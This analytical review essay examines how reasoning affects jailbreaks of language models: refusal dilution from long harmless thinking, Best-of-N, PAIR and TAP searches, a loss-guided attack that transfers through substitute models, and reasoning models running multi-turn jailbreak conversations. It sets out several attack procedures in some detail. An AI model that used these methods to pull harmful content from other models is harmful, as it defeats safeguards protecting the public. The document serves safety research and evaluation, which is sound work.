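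In reasoning models, the thinking also helps maintain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and pushed the model's activations away from refusal. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when it kept its original thinking and 70% when that thinking was removed. When the model wrote new thinking under the same push, compliance rose to 94%. With the new thinking kept but the push removed, the model still complied with 48%.

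So thinking can strengthen or undermine a refusal, depending on what the thinking contains. These results come from one small model. The researchers also tried different layers and reported the best rates, which favours the intervention. Even so, the gap between 39% and 70% is far too large to be due to chance on 100 requests.

### Long thinking about something harmless

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long reasoning about something harmless weakened refusal. Their pilot used s1-32B, which Muennighoff and colleagues had trained for their work on budget forcing. The model complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its thinking to a short placeholder, 51% when it thought naturally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

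These differences are much larger than sampling error, but the longest condition used a different prompt, whose wording may explain part of the rise from 51% to 80%. The model also matters, because s1-32B already complied with half the requests without intervention. Yong and Bach found that reasoning training of this kind can undo much of a model's safety.

The full attack succeeded on 99% of 100 HarmBench requests against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against OpenAI's o4-mini, 100% against xAI's Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three older attacks reached 69%, 65%, 66% and 22% on the same models. The full attack also succeeded every time against four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and all four commercial models date from 2025, so these rates do not show how vulnerable current systems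 are.

The headline rates come from the complete attack, and no version of it varied only the length of the thinking, so the rates are evidence that the attack worked but don't explain why it did.

A test on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini came closer to varying the thinking alone. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests at each level, that is 36, 38 and 34 successes. If the true rate were 72% at every level, the standard error of each figure would be

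√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 6.3 percentage points,

and the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 9 points. The largest observed difference is 8.

Using the same 50 requests at every effort level would make the comparison more precise, but not enough to distinguish an effect of effort from chance. In the most favourable case, only four requests would have changed outcome between low and high effort, all in the same direction. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

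Zhao and colleagues fairly conclude that raising the effort setting does not reliably make the model more robust, but the test is too small to show that effort makes no difference. The data can't rule out that going from minimal to high effort reduced the success rate by around 20 points, or increased it by more than 10. The setting may also have had little effect on how much the model thought.

### Refusal dilution

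Zhao and colleagues call their explanation "refusal dilution". A model chooses each new token by drawing on the tokens before it, giving some more weight than others. As the harmless thinking grows longer, the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what the model draws on. The internal signal for refusal then weakens until it can no longer stop the model from answering.

They tested this on Qwen3-14B. Removing the refusal direction raised its harmful compliance from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore had strong control over refusal in this model. (Yamaguchi and colleagues found removal less dependable in their four reasoning models, and it typically also cost 5% to 30% of their performance on ordinary reasoning tests.)

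The strength of the refusal signal is the projection of the activation h onto the refusal direction, scaled to length one:

R = h · r / |r|.

The researchers generated one long piece of harmless thinking and removed tokens from its middle to get six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, with the same prompt each time. As the thinking got longer, the refusal signal for harmful requests fell, mainly in the later layers, while the signal for harmless requests stayed fairly stable. The signal also fell in gpt-oss-20b, though less clearly, between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

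This is the best evidence for dilution, because the prompt stays the same while the length changes. But it measures an internal signal, not refusals. A signal can weaken considerably without falling below the level at which the model's behaviour changes. The researchers did not report how often the model refused at each of the six lengths.

Next they measured attention, the weight that the model gives to earlier tokens. As thinking grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the harmless part of the prompt fell by about a sixth, from 0.190 to 0.158. The drop is in the predicted direction, but it is unclear whether it is large enough to explain a lost refusal.

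To test for a causal effect, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They selected the 60 heads whose attention to the harmful request fell most consistently as the thinking got longer. Switching off six of these weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads. Heads from earlier layers had a larger effect than heads from later ones.

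The test shows that these heads help maintain the signal, but it again measured only the signal and not the model's answers, so it does not establish that long thinking weakens refusals through these heads. A stronger test would restore the heads' attention to the request during long thinking and check whether the model starts refusing again.

### Length, subject and position

If length alone diluted a refusal, a long stretch of unrelated text in the prompt should too. The evidence is mixed. When Fu and colleagues placed an openly harmful request in 64,000 tokens of text from old books, 15 models still avoided the harmful answer 95% of the time on average, compared with 100% without the extra text. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, falling to 55%.

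Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found a much larger effect in models that answered without long thinking. Harmless text in the prompt raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but slightly lowered it on Mistral-7B. The result depended on where the request appeared in the prompt, and text related to the request had far more effect than unrelated text, so length is only part of the explanation. The same harmless material can also weaken a refusal without any thinking.

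The effect can reverse. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell well below its original 80%. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of these changes may reflect a general breakdown more than a change in safety.

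However, a model may give its own recent conclusions more weight than text in a prompt, or treat them as part of a task it has already agreed to do. None of these experiments put the same text in both the prompt and the model's thinking.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies by Ri and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues mostly describe different situations. In the first, models thought naturally about jailbreak-style prompts from existing collections. The outcome was usually settled early, and more thinking changed little. In the second, the researchers made models think at length about an unrelated subject. A model can stick to its initial course while thinking about a request, and still lose track of that request after tens of thousands of tokens about something else.

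The two studies come closest to a direct conflict over thinking that is extended past its natural end. Ri and colleagues found almost no effect, while compliance rose by 29 points in Zhao and colleagues' pilot on s1-32B. But Ri and colleagues blocked the end-of-thinking marker and left the prompt unchanged, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt. The studies also used different models.

An early decision might also explain both sets of results. The attack's prompt might lead the model to comply before it starts thinking, with the long thinking as a by-product. Ri and colleagues raise this question about jailbreaks in general and leave it open. The signal falls as thinking gets longer even when the prompt is fixed, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation, but without refusal rates at each length, we can't rule it out.

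*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) gives a third account, based on a probe trained to detect refusal and applied throughout the thinking. In poorly protected reasoning models, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the thinking, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-protected models showed little or no drop. Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that suppressed refusal most reduced attack success to below 10%.

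That last result is more direct than the head test by Zhao and colleagues, because it comes from measuring the answers. The high score during the thinking is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on examples of refusal only from harmful requests and examples of compliance only from ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. Yong and Bach found that models can recognise harm and still comply.

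These explanations predict different results on the prompts that Zhao and colleagues used. If the decision comes early, a probe on the first thinking token should already predict compliance. If dilution is responsible, the probe should predict refusal at first, and the refusal signal should then decline steadily as the thinking gets longer. If the refusal collapses at the end, the signal should stay high until the last few tokens. Applying the probe of Ri and colleagues to these prompts and tracking the signal through to the answer would do much to show which explanation is correct.

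Researchers could separate the effect of the thinking's length from that of its subject by keeping the prompt fixed and testing short and long thinking about the request and about something else. They would need to count refusals as well as measure the signal. Putting the same unrelated text in the prompt instead would show whether it matters that the model produced the text as its own thinking.

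A final test would restore the lost part of the refusal signal just before the model answers. If dilution caused the failure, the model should refuse again. The amount restored would have to match the amount lost during the long thinking, because a large enough addition along the refusal direction makes a model refuse nearly anything. For the same reason, the addition should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

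The answer would affect how a defender should use computation. If the outcome is set at the start, a probe on the first token could flag a dangerous prompt with almost no computation, before the model does any thinking. If dilution is the problem, having the model return to the original request just before answering should help more than having it think for longer. If the refusal collapses in the last few tokens, the defender would need to retrain the step from thinking to answer, and more thinking would not fix it.

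## Jailbreaking as a search guided by a score

Attackers can also use extra computation, and automated attacks did so before reasoning models existed. In these attacks, a program writes a prompt, sends it to the target, and tries again if the target refuses. Further tries help more when the program can use information from the failures. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave their attack a numerical score for every failed prompt. The attack jailbroke o1-preview on 56% of tasks, compared with 16% and 20% for two older methods.

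### PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to the characters of a harmful request, sends it to the target and repeats this until it gets a harmful answer. The attack doesn't use failed tries to guide later ones. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% of 159 HarmBench requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. People checked every answer that the automated judge flagged. A single try with the unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time.

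The random changes help because they make the attempts differ. On three models, 500 altered requests succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as 500 copies of the original. But the successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again.

To predict the success rate after N tries, they fitted the curve

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each target. The two Claude figures imply a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries cuts the left-hand side roughly in half. At that rate, 100,000 tries would raise the success rate from 78% to only about 88%. Even this is a rough guide, because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that Best-of-N success does not follow a clean curve of this type.

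*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attack in which a language model writes prompts and uses its failures to revise them. After each failure, the model receives its own prompt, the target's reply and a judge's yes-or-no verdict, then writes a short assessment of what to improve and a new prompt. The reply can be useful even when the verdict is no, for instance if the target explains what it objected to.

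Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds for each request, for a maximum of 90 queries. It succeeded on 48% of 100 requests against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Most successes came in the first or second round, and later rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse, because the attacking model got stuck in a loop.

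*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which explores several lines of attack at once. The attacking model writes four variations of each prompt, and another model discards those that no longer match the original request. The target answers the rest, a judge scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

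On 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded 84% of the time with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded 44% of the time with an average of 47.1. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variation per prompt, TAP's success rate fell to 48%. Keeping the off-topic prompts that TAP normally discards lowered the rate only to 72%, but more than doubled the number of queries. The search also depends heavily on its judge. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate fell to 4%, because GPT-3.5 wrongly labeled failed attempts as successful and so ended the search after about four queries.

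### Why a graded score can help

Suppose you have forgotten the code to a four-digit lock. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each wrong guess rules out only that code, so you may need all 10,000 tries.

Now suppose the lock also shows how many digits are correct. Start with 0000 and change only the first digit. If the count goes up, the new digit is right. If it goes down, zero was right. If it stays the same, try another digit. Each position takes at most nine more tries, so you need at most

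1 + (4 × 9) = 37

tries in total. For a lock with n digits, the maximum grows as 9n + 1 instead of 10^n, so the advantage increases rapidly with the length of the code.

Jailbreaking lacks the lock's exact count and separately solvable digits, and wording that helps in one prompt may do nothing in another. Following the score can also lead to a promising prompt that no small change will improve, so the search needs a way to go back and try something else.

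Scores also differ in how much information they give. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe PAIR and TAP as methods that use yes-or-no feedback, but TAP ranks its prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. This finer scale gave no measurable benefit against GPT-4 Turbo. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced it with a yes or no, the success rate went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request in 50, with about the same number of queries.

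The likely reason is that the judge's instructions assign every refusal a score of 1. If the target refuses every prompt in a round, the prompts all tie, and the scores give the search no basis for choosing among them. To guide an attack on a target that nearly always refuses, a score has to show which refused prompts came closer to working.

### A score that separates one refusal from another

Sabbaghi and colleagues get such a score from the target's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. For each task, the attacker picks an opening that a compliant answer might have and calculates how likely the target is to begin that way. The score, or loss, for a prompt P is

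L(P) = −log Pr(chosen opening | P),

and lower is better. If the opening has a probability of one in a million after one prompt and one in a thousand after another, the target will almost certainly refuse both. But the losses are 13.8 and 6.9 (using natural logarithms), so the search can continue from the second prompt.

GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to a request, uses the same kind of loss to choose individual tokens. Sabbaghi and colleagues use it to improve a set of written instructions, from which an attacking model writes ordinary readable prompts. Each round has four steps:

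1. The attacking model writes 16 prompts from the current instructions, and the program calculates their losses.
2. A feedback model reads prompts in order of loss and writes down what seems to make the better ones better. It does this eight times, with different samples of the prompts.
3. A refining model uses each piece of feedback to rewrite the instructions, which gives eight new versions.
4. The program scores each version by the best prompt it produces, adds it to a list of at most 32, and continues from the best version on the list.

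The fourth step lets the search backtrack. If all eight new versions are worse than an older one, the next round starts from the older one. The feedback model receives the order of the prompts but not their losses, because weak models lost track of the numbers when long prompts separated them.

The design comes from methods for solving mathematics problems. The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to sample many complete solutions and have a verifier pick the best. A verifier that scores each step allows a more efficient search, because the solver can abandon a line of reasoning as soon as it goes wrong and return to an earlier point. In the attack, each step is a revision of the instructions, and the loss serves as the verifier. The loss needs no training, unlike a mathematics verifier, which usually has to be trained on steps that people have marked.

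However, the loss measures only how likely the target is to begin with the chosen opening. A model can start with a refusal and then comply, or start agreeably and give nothing harmful. On one well-defended target, the successful prompts did not produce the chosen opening, and their losses remained high but were still lower on average than those of failed prompts. That difference was enough to make the score useful.

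### Results on open-weight targets

The researchers chose 50 tasks at random from HarmBench and ran the search for 15 rounds on each. The attacking model, which also wrote the feedback and the revisions, was usually Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023. When an automated judge flagged an answer as harmful, three experts reviewed it without knowing which method had produced it. The answer counted only if all three agreed that it was harmful.

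The table gives attack success rates. Adaptive Attack combines a handwritten template with random search, and AutoDAN-Turbo uses a library of strategies built in advance. RR marks models retrained with circuit breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and R2D2 is an adversarially trained model.

| Target | GCG | Adaptive Attack | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
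| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 48% | 36% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 100% | 62% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B RR | 2% | 0% | 26% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B RR | 6% | 0% | 40% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 12% | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial Reasoning had the best result, or tied for it, on every target except Llama 3 8B, and it never did worse than TAP. With 50 tasks, a 12-point gap is only six tasks, little more than one standard error. The 30-point gap on Mistral 7B RR is much harder to attribute to chance.

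None of these targets is a reasoning model, so the table doesn't show whether reasoning protects a model against the attack. The methods also had different budgets. For each task, Adversarial Reasoning could use up to 240 replies from the target and about 1,900 loss calculations, while the standard version of PAIR stops at 90 replies. Adversarial Reasoning averaged 48 queries per success, compared with 33 for PAIR and 20 for TAP. The 48 seems to exclude loss calculations, since a single round takes 128 of them.

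### How much the score contributes

Sabbaghi and colleagues reduced the difference in budgets by extending PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, the same number as their own method. PAIR found only two more jailbreaks after round three, or 11% of its total, whereas their method found 37% of its jailbreaks after that point.

These percentages imply that PAIR had broken about 16 tasks by the end of round three and Adversarial Reasoning about 19. In the remaining rounds, PAIR broke two more and Adversarial Reasoning about 11 more. Most of Adversarial Reasoning's advantage therefore appeared late, as one would expect if the score lets a search keep improving after the easy tasks are broken. Repeated refusals tended to make PAIR's attacking model drift away from the original request.

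The search helped a weak attacker most. These are the success rates against Llama 3 8B with two attacking models, of which Vicuna is the weaker:

| Method | Vicuna 13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 20% | 66% |
| TAP | 18% | 76% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 64% | 88% |

With the search, Vicuna did about as well as Mixtral did in PAIR. For an attacker, extra computation during the attack can partly replace a better model.

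The researchers also tested whether the feedback was actually useful. They took ten tasks that the attack had solved against Llama 3 8B RR after more than one round, and repeated the search while giving the feedback model the prompts in the wrong order. The attack solved five tasks when the prompts were ordered from worst to best, and four when the order was random.

This probably overstates the value of the feedback. The ten tasks were ones the attack had already solved with the correct order, so that condition scored ten out of ten by construction. The attacking model writes its prompts with some randomness, so a second run with the correct order might also have failed on a few. The misordered runs also kept the rest of the search, including choosing the best instructions by loss, so their four or five successes may show how far selection can go without good feedback.

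A more direct test would replace the loss with a yes-or-no score and keep the rest of the search the same. The paper's ablations do not include this test. Its results fit the idea that a graded score makes jailbreaking easier, but the method also differs from PAIR and TAP in its feedback, its refining model and its number of prompts.

### When a substitute model supplies the score

To calculate the loss, an attacker needs the probability that the target model assigns to text it may never write. This makes the attack white-box, though it needs less access than GCG, which calculates how each change to the prompt would affect the loss. In theory, a company could expose its model to this attack without releasing the weights if its API returned full token probabilities. An earlier team had tried to work out GPT-4's full probabilities from those of the five most likely tokens. Sabbaghi and colleagues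 still treated GPT-4o as a closed model because OpenAI might not keep the feature that method relied on.

With reasoning models, a reliable score is also harder to calculate because the probability of a given opening depends on the model's preceding reasoning, which varies between runs. The attacker would need to see or sample that reasoning.

For closed models, the researchers ran the search on open-weight substitutes and sent the resulting prompts to the real target. They tried Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B RR and R2D2 separately as substitutes, then used the average of all three losses. They also compared sending only the best prompt with sending every prompt the search produced. Ranges in the table cover the three substitutes used separately.

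| Target | PAIR | TAP | Best prompt, one substitute | All prompts, one substitute | All prompts, three substitutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 12–18% | 54–66% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92% | 90% | 34–56% | 84–96% | 96% |

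Using a substitute model weakens the attack considerably. The loss measures how close a prompt comes to working on the substitute, and the prompts that come closest there may not be the ones that come closest on the target. The search also no longer adapts to the target, because the target's responses don't affect the next round. The single best prompt did worse than PAIR and TAP on every model in the table.

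Sending all the prompts makes up for much of this, because the attacker gets up to 240 tries (16 prompts in each of 15 rounds) and needs only one success. Part of the 56% success rate on o1-preview therefore comes from the number of tries. But the number of prompts was presumably the same with one substitute as with three, and averaging the three losses raised success on o1-preview from at most 30% (15 tasks) to 56% (28 tasks), so the better score evidently produced better prompts. The improvement was also large on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there was little or none on the other three models, which were easier to jailbreak.

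The figure for o1-preview is imprecise, with a standard error of about seven percentage points on 50 tasks. The researchers could not turn off the randomness in o1-preview's output, and they sent a prompt up to three times if the content filter blocked it. Chance may also explain why one substitute's best prompt worked on 10% of tasks while all of its prompts together worked on only 6%.

A few days earlier, the same team had published a much lower success rate of 26% against o1-preview, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. Cisco, where some of the researchers worked, described the test as an automated attack on 50 random HarmBench prompts, the same sample size as in the paper. Cisco did not say in its post how many prompts the attack sent for each task, so the reason for the increase from 26% to 56% is unclear.

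A stronger attacking model did not make up for the missing score. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the attacker in PAIR, it succeeded on 16% of tasks against both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Mixtral, which is not a reasoning model, PAIR had succeeded on 16% and 20%, respectively. They conclude that an attacker's reasoning needs outside guidance to break strong targets. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from one reasoning model in one attack and the scored search again had the larger budget, but it does show that reasoning by the attacker doesn't automatically help.

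### Two ways to search a library of strategies

*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) added search to AutoDAN-Turbo, which normally retrieves strategies from its library and writes one prompt from them each round. The best-of-N version writes several prompts from the same strategies, sends them all and keeps the one whose answer a judge scores highest. Unlike the attack by Hughes and colleagues, it carries this result into the next round.

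The other version uses beam search. It starts with single strategies, adds another strategy to each, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring combinations, and repeats. Both versions are black-box, and DeepSeek-R1 served as attacker and judge. The table shows success rates on HarmBench's 400 requests.

| Target | One prompt | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
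| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 24.9% | 26.1% | 28.0% | 33.7% |

Both methods improved a lot against the two Llama models and ended with similar results. A beam of eight did clearly better than best of eight against o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Liu and Xiao attribute this to combinations of strategies that no single prompt would have used.

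But the two eights mean different things. Best of eight sends eight prompts per round. A beam of eight starts with eight and then tests each of them with every unused strategy in a pool that must hold more than eight. Even with a pool of nine and combinations of only two strategies, that is

8 + (8 × 8) = 72

prompts per round. Beam search therefore had at least nine times as many tries, and a fair comparison would give best-of-N the same number. Best-of-N was already levelling off between four and eight prompts, so more tries might not have closed the gap, but Liu and Xiao did not run that test.

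They also did not compare the judge's score with a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge gives every refusal the lowest score, it has the same limitation as the judge in TAP. In that case, many rounds against o4-mini may have ended in a tie, because it resisted most of the attacks.

### Why o1-preview can benefit from thinking and still fail

OpenAI found that attacks on o1-preview succeeded less often when it thought for longer. The 56% success rate does not contradict this. Sabbaghi and colleagues varied the attack but not how long the target thought, so their result can't show whether a different amount of thinking would have raised or lowered the rate.

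The tasks also differ. In OpenAI's experiment, longer thinking helped the defending model most on arithmetic and on tasks with explicit rules. HarmBench requests are closer to the misuse prompts in that experiment, where longer thinking did little to stop OpenAI's attacking model. The two papers' results are largely consistent on this kind of task.

OpenAI's attacking model also had far fewer attempts (25) than the transfer attack, which could send 240 prompts. If each prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once about 12% of the time with 25 prompts and 70% of the time with 240. Even if longer thinking halved the chance per prompt, an attacker with 240 prompts would still succeed about 45% of the time.

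Sabbaghi and colleagues warn that defenders who rely on more reasoning overlook that attackers can use it too. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, they describe their result as giving attackers more "thinking time". Their attack uses that time mostly to write and score many drafts, rather than to think longer before each one.

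## Reasoning models as attackers in conversation

A reasoning model can attack more simply than a scored search, which needs a program to write, rank and revise prompts. The model talks to the target over several turns and plans each message in its thinking, which the target doesn't see. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four such attackers in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%, though individual conversations succeeded much less often. The experiment shows that some reasoning models are good at this kind of attack, but there is much less evidence that thinking is the reason.

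### Four attackers and nine targets

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The researchers used Grok 3 to generate 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven areas such as cybercrime and weapons, and checked them by hand. Each attacker had one conversation of ten turns with each of nine targets about each request, which makes

4 × 9 × 70 = 2,520 conversations

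and 25,200 replies to score. Only the attacker's instructions contained the harmful request, so the target had to judge it from what the attacker chose to write.

The researchers call the attackers "autonomous" because no person intervened once a conversation had started. But they had given the attackers detailed instructions, refined through extensive pretesting, on how to spread an attack over several turns, how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. An attacker that received only a brief order to jailbreak the target appeared unable to succeed. The attackers also mostly used the kinds of persuasion that the instructions suggested. Some of the skill therefore came from the people who wrote the instructions, although anyone who has such instructions can reuse them without that skill.

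### What the 97.14% counts

Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed harmful guidance that a layperson could follow. For the headline figure, a request counted as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a 5 on any turn. This happened for 68 of the 70 requests.

With so many chances, even a mediocre attack would score well. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 36 would be

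1 − 0.9^36 ≈ 97.7%.

The rates for individual attackers also pool results, in their case over nine targets:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score against any target | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00% (63 of 70) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% (61 of 70) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% (50 of 70) | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% (9 of 70) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

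The average harm score partly measures the attacker's persistence. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking for more once it had succeeded, sometimes because it recognized the jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which explains how it could have the highest average without succeeding on the most requests.

Attack success varied even more across targets than across attackers. At least one attacker got a top score against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B on 71.43%, against GPT-4o on 61.43%, against o4-mini on 34.29%, against Llama 3.1 70B on 32.86%, and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two requests. Whether a target was a reasoning model did not predict well how much it resisted. Llama 3.1 70B, a non-reasoning model, resisted about as well as the reasoning model o4-mini.

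These figures imply that between 10% and about 45% of conversations succeeded. The seven target rates correspond to 255 target-request pairs with at least one successful attack, so at least 255 of the 2,520 conversations succeeded. The other two targets, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, seem to have ranked no higher than joint second, which would add at most 100 pairs. Even if the three stronger attackers had succeeded on all 355 pairs, and Qwen3 had broken all nine targets on each of its nine requests, only 1,146 conversations would have succeeded. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the average success rate was below 3%.

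### The judges and the direct requests

The judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Two of them were also targets, so they graded some of their own replies. The judges agreed well on which replies were worse, but less well on the exact score. Hagendorff and colleagues measured an average intraclass correlation, which is high when judges' ratings rise and fall together, of 0.883 out of 1. Cohen's kappa, which measures how often judges choose the same score beyond what chance would produce, averaged only 0.516.

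This matters because the main results depend on how many replies scored exactly 5. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores, so a reply presumably needed a 5 from every judge, which would make the count strict. They also scored 100 random replies themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges', with an intraclass correlation of 0.925. But only 2.31% to 7.89% of replies received a 5, depending on the subject, so a random hundred would contain just a handful, too few to check how reliably the judges gave that score. The researchers also could not confirm that the harmful answers were accurate.

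As a control, they sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average harm score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most top-scoring replies, gave them on only three requests, compared with 63 in conversation. This comparison exaggerates the effect of conversation because each target had one chance to fail on a direct request and 40 in the main experiment (four attackers with ten turns each). A fairer control would have rephrased the direct request 40 times. The average score is better evidence, since extra tries alone do not raise an average. In conversation, it was between 1.7 and 2.2 for the three stronger attackers.

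Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score on direct requests, but it was by far the hardest target to jailbreak in conversation. Testing it only with direct requests would have given a misleading measure of its resistance to jailbreaks.

Comparisons with other conversational attacks are also risky. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five multi-turn attacks with the same limits on turns, retries and sampled strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage with smaller budgets, and changing the judge substantially changed the measured success rates. Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rate with those in other papers.

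### Why Qwen3 failed

Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model, but it tended to tell targets which questions it planned to ask or explain its strategy to them, although its instructions forbade this. The targets then refused. It also confused its role and began trying to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out.

So being able to plan in private does not help an attacker that puts the plan in its messages. Qwen3's failure also doesn't show that the whole model family is poor at attacking. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a much smaller Qwen3 model, altered to stop it refusing, to run the TAP search against Claude Opus 4.8. It obtained harmful answers to 8.52% of 7,826 requests, counting only answers that at least four of five judges confirmed. TAP's program keeps track of the search, so the attacking model may have fewer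 chances to depart from its role.

### Did thinking cause the success?

The published version of Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) adds a comparison with a non-reasoning attacker, which the August 2025 preprint lacked. DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions and attacked the nine targets on ten randomly chosen requests. Only four of the 900 replies got the top score, and the average score was 0.885. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential" for high success rates.

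DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are more closely matched than most of the models compared, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base. R1's average harm score was 1.845, about twice V3's. But V3 also scored higher than Qwen3 235B, which averaged 0.55, so a non-reasoning attacker beat one of the four reasoning attackers. The sample of ten requests is also small, given that the share of top-scoring replies varied more than threefold between subjects.

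The control shows that R1 was a better attacker than V3 in this setting, but not that time spent thinking made the difference or that more of it would help further. The training that taught R1 to reason may also have made it better at pursuing a goal over ten turns, and R1 might have kept that advantage with its thinking switched off.

Testing whether reasoning itself helps the attacker requires running the same model with thinking on and off, with the same instructions and number of turns. Neither of the article's controls does this, though some Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash allow thinking to be turned on or off. It would also help to give V3 a private place for notes. If that closed most of the gap with R1, R1's advantage would come from hiding its plan from the target, not from thinking longer.

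The closest test of whether written reasoning helps a given attacker used older models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that when Mixtral attacked Vicuna using PAIR, removing the written assessment of the last attempt reduced performance only slightly. Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that PAIR performed no better with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker than with Mixtral.

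Training in attacking may matter more than general reasoning ability. In *SIRAJ* (2025), a model trained to attack AI agents gained more from extra rounds against GPT-5 than plain DeepSeek-R1 did, even though the trained model had used only three rounds in training.

Hagendorff and colleagues also found that a simple defence, which required no extra thinking budget, removed most of R1's advantage. They appended a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought or escalated harm. On ten requests, R1 got five top-scoring replies out of 900, and its average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855, about the level of V3 against undefended targets. The attacker had no chance to adapt its instructions to the reminder, and the researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

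### "Alignment regression"

The preprint uses "alignment regression" for the possibility that each new generation of reasoning models erodes the safety of the previous, non-reasoning generation. The published version broadens the term to cover successive generations of increasingly capable models undermining earlier ones. Its introduction says the results foreshadow this dynamic, while its discussion says they "document" it.

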